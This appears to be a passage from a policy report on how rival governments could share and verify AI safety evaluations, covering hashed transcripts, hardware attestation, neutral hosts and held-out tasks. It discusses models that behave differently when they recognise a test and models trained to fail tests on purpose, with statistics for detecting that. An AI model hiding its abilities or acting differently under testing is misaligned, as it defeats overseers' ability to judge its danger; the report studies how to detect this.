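Allies already share some unpublished evidence, for instance when the British and American institutes test a model together. Rivals have to be more selective about what they share. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers whether cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival opportunities to do harm. It identifies research on verification and shared protocols as potentially suitable areas.

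Singer's two limits, on ways of prompting models to reveal sensitive data and on specialist knowledge in fields such as biology, leave governments plenty to discuss. At the event that China Daily covered, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested two topics: how to build test environments that actually contain a model, and how to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test. A country doesn't lose much if its rival gets better at either, because it is safer when the rival's AI agents stay contained. MacCarthy and Schonander add a third topic, the unsolved problem of keeping safeguards in place on open-weight models.

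Who should receive a warning depends on the danger. In biology, the American and Chinese governments fear many of the same third parties, so a private warning can be safer than a public one. Asia Society thinks this may make biological, radiological and nuclear risks the easiest place to start. In hacking, each government is a likely target of the other, so an American tester may prefer to publish a flaw after the vendor has fixed it rather than tell the Chinese government privately beforehand.

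It is also unclear who would receive the evidence in Beijing. CAISI's nearest Chinese counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutions. It doesn't test models itself, though several of its members do. Shanghai AI Laboratory could explain its own scores to an American tester but couldn't promise that a ministry would act on a warning.

### How a recipient could check a report

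Suppose Beijing tells Washington that a closed Chinese model can't take over a company network. If Beijing would say this even if it were false, Washington learns nothing from the statement. An admission that the model is dangerous would be more credible, but Beijing might still be exaggerating to look strong. Washington therefore needs checks that work whatever Beijing's motives are.

With an open-weight model, the recipient can repeat the test. CAISI and Shanghai AI Laboratory could do this together now. Both would download the same model and compare hashes, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the file. They would agree on a budget and a set of tasks built around flaws that vendors had already fixed, then test separately and exchange scores.

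If the model's true success rate were 45% and each side made 100 attempts, chance alone would produce a gap of more than about 14 percentage points only one time in twenty. A larger gap would suggest that the two sides' methods differed, and both sides could look for the reason in the transcripts. Neither side would have revealed anything about its best models. Each would have learned how competent the other's testers were, which would help it judge their later reports on models it couldn't test. But a low score wouldn't prove that a side's testers were poor, because that side could have held back its best methods.

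For a closed model, the sender's testers could make 100 attempts at a task and send the recipient a hash of each transcript. The recipient would then choose 20 transcripts to read, and the hashes would show whether anyone had changed them since. If the sender had doctored ten transcripts before hashing them, the recipient would have about a 90% chance of picking at least one. This method needs only ordinary software, but the recipient still has to recognise a forgery. The sender could also have made 300 attempts and sent hashes for only the 100 that suited it. And the method doesn't work when the transcripts are too dangerous to show to anyone.

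Hashes can't prove which model produced a transcript. To prove that, the sender could use hardware that signs a statement identifying the program and model file it has loaded. Some servers with recent AI chips have the basic features, and the statement doesn't have to reveal the model's parameters. But the recipient must trust the chipmaker and believe that nobody has tampered with the machine. China may not trust an American chipmaker, and the United States may not trust a machine in a Chinese government building. A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the hardware, because it shows mathematically that a computer did a calculation correctly, without revealing the secret data it used. So far, such proofs seem to need far too much computing power for the largest models.

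A neutral host could avoid some of these problems. Suppose Singapore ran a secure computing centre where a Chinese developer loaded its model and American testers loaded their tasks. Neither would see what the other had brought, and Singapore would report only the score. The host would need expert staff and excellent security, since many spies would want to steal the files it held. An American company might also need an export licence to send a model to Singapore, like the one Washington required for Anthropic's models in June.

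Governments have begun to consider an international institution that could help with this, though it doesn't exist yet. On the day the UN panel published its brief, 22 countries adopted a declaration on human control of AI, led by Finland's president and Norway's prime minister. dpa-AFX reports that Guterres noted the call for states to explore an institution able to set standards, "enable verification" and bring governments together when models cross capability thresholds.

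The methods that work today are repeating tests on open-weight models, comparing hashes, and checking samples of transcripts that are safe to show. Statements signed by hardware might work between countries that trust the same hardware supplier. Even a perfect proof would show only that a stated test ran on a stated model, not that the testers had tried hard to bring out the model's abilities or that the sender had no stronger model elsewhere.

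### Whether shared tests help a rival build or hide a capability

Critics can object that sharing a good test helps a rival develop the ability it measures, because the rival learns what to train for and how to recognise success. A rival that knows the test can also train its model to fail it on purpose. The severity of both risks depends on what a government shares.

Definitions and thresholds contain almost no know-how, but they could help a developer hide a model's ability. A developer who knows that the limit is one success in ten attempts can stop improving the test set-up once the model reaches one in twelve. A government can reduce this risk by describing the harm and roughly how much ability would worry it, while keeping the exact test private.

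Methods are riskier to share because some of them are for elicitation, which means getting a model to perform at its best. If the British institute passed on the tools and instructions that it had spent two weeks improving, a rival could get the same gain in a morning. But governments can share their rules for grading answers, keeping logs and calculating margins of error, because these don't make any model better at hacking. They can also say how many hours and tokens they used on a test, which would help a recipient interpret the score without copying the set-up.

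A summary result can encourage a rival by showing that something is possible. In hacking, this risk is smaller than it sounds because developers already advertise their models' best scores. An incident notice can help an attacker if it describes a weakness that has not been fixed. The sender can leave out the details of the weakness until engineers have fixed it, and the recipient can still disconnect the affected machines without them.

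The critics are largely right about tasks and transcripts, because a developer can train a model on shared tasks to raise its score or to make it fail, and a transcript of a successful attack is good training material. Governments should therefore share old tasks and keep new ones of equal difficulty private. If they can run both sets on a model, they can look for signs of cheating. A model that solves 60% of the shared tasks and 30% of the new ones was probably trained on the shared set. If it solves only 5% of the shared tasks and 30% of the new ones, it may have learned to hide its ability. With 50 tasks in each set, chance would rarely produce either gap.

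Access to a closed model is the hardest kind of sharing to defend, because a rival's testers could save thousands of the model's answers and use them to train a copy, a practice called distillation. Chinese researchers argue that they can't assess a system's safety properly without access to it, and Asia Society observes that the US government can easily see this as pressure to hand over technology. Both sides have a point, because answers that reveal a danger can also help to train a copy. Limiting the number of questions would slow copying, but it would also make it harder to find out what the model can do.
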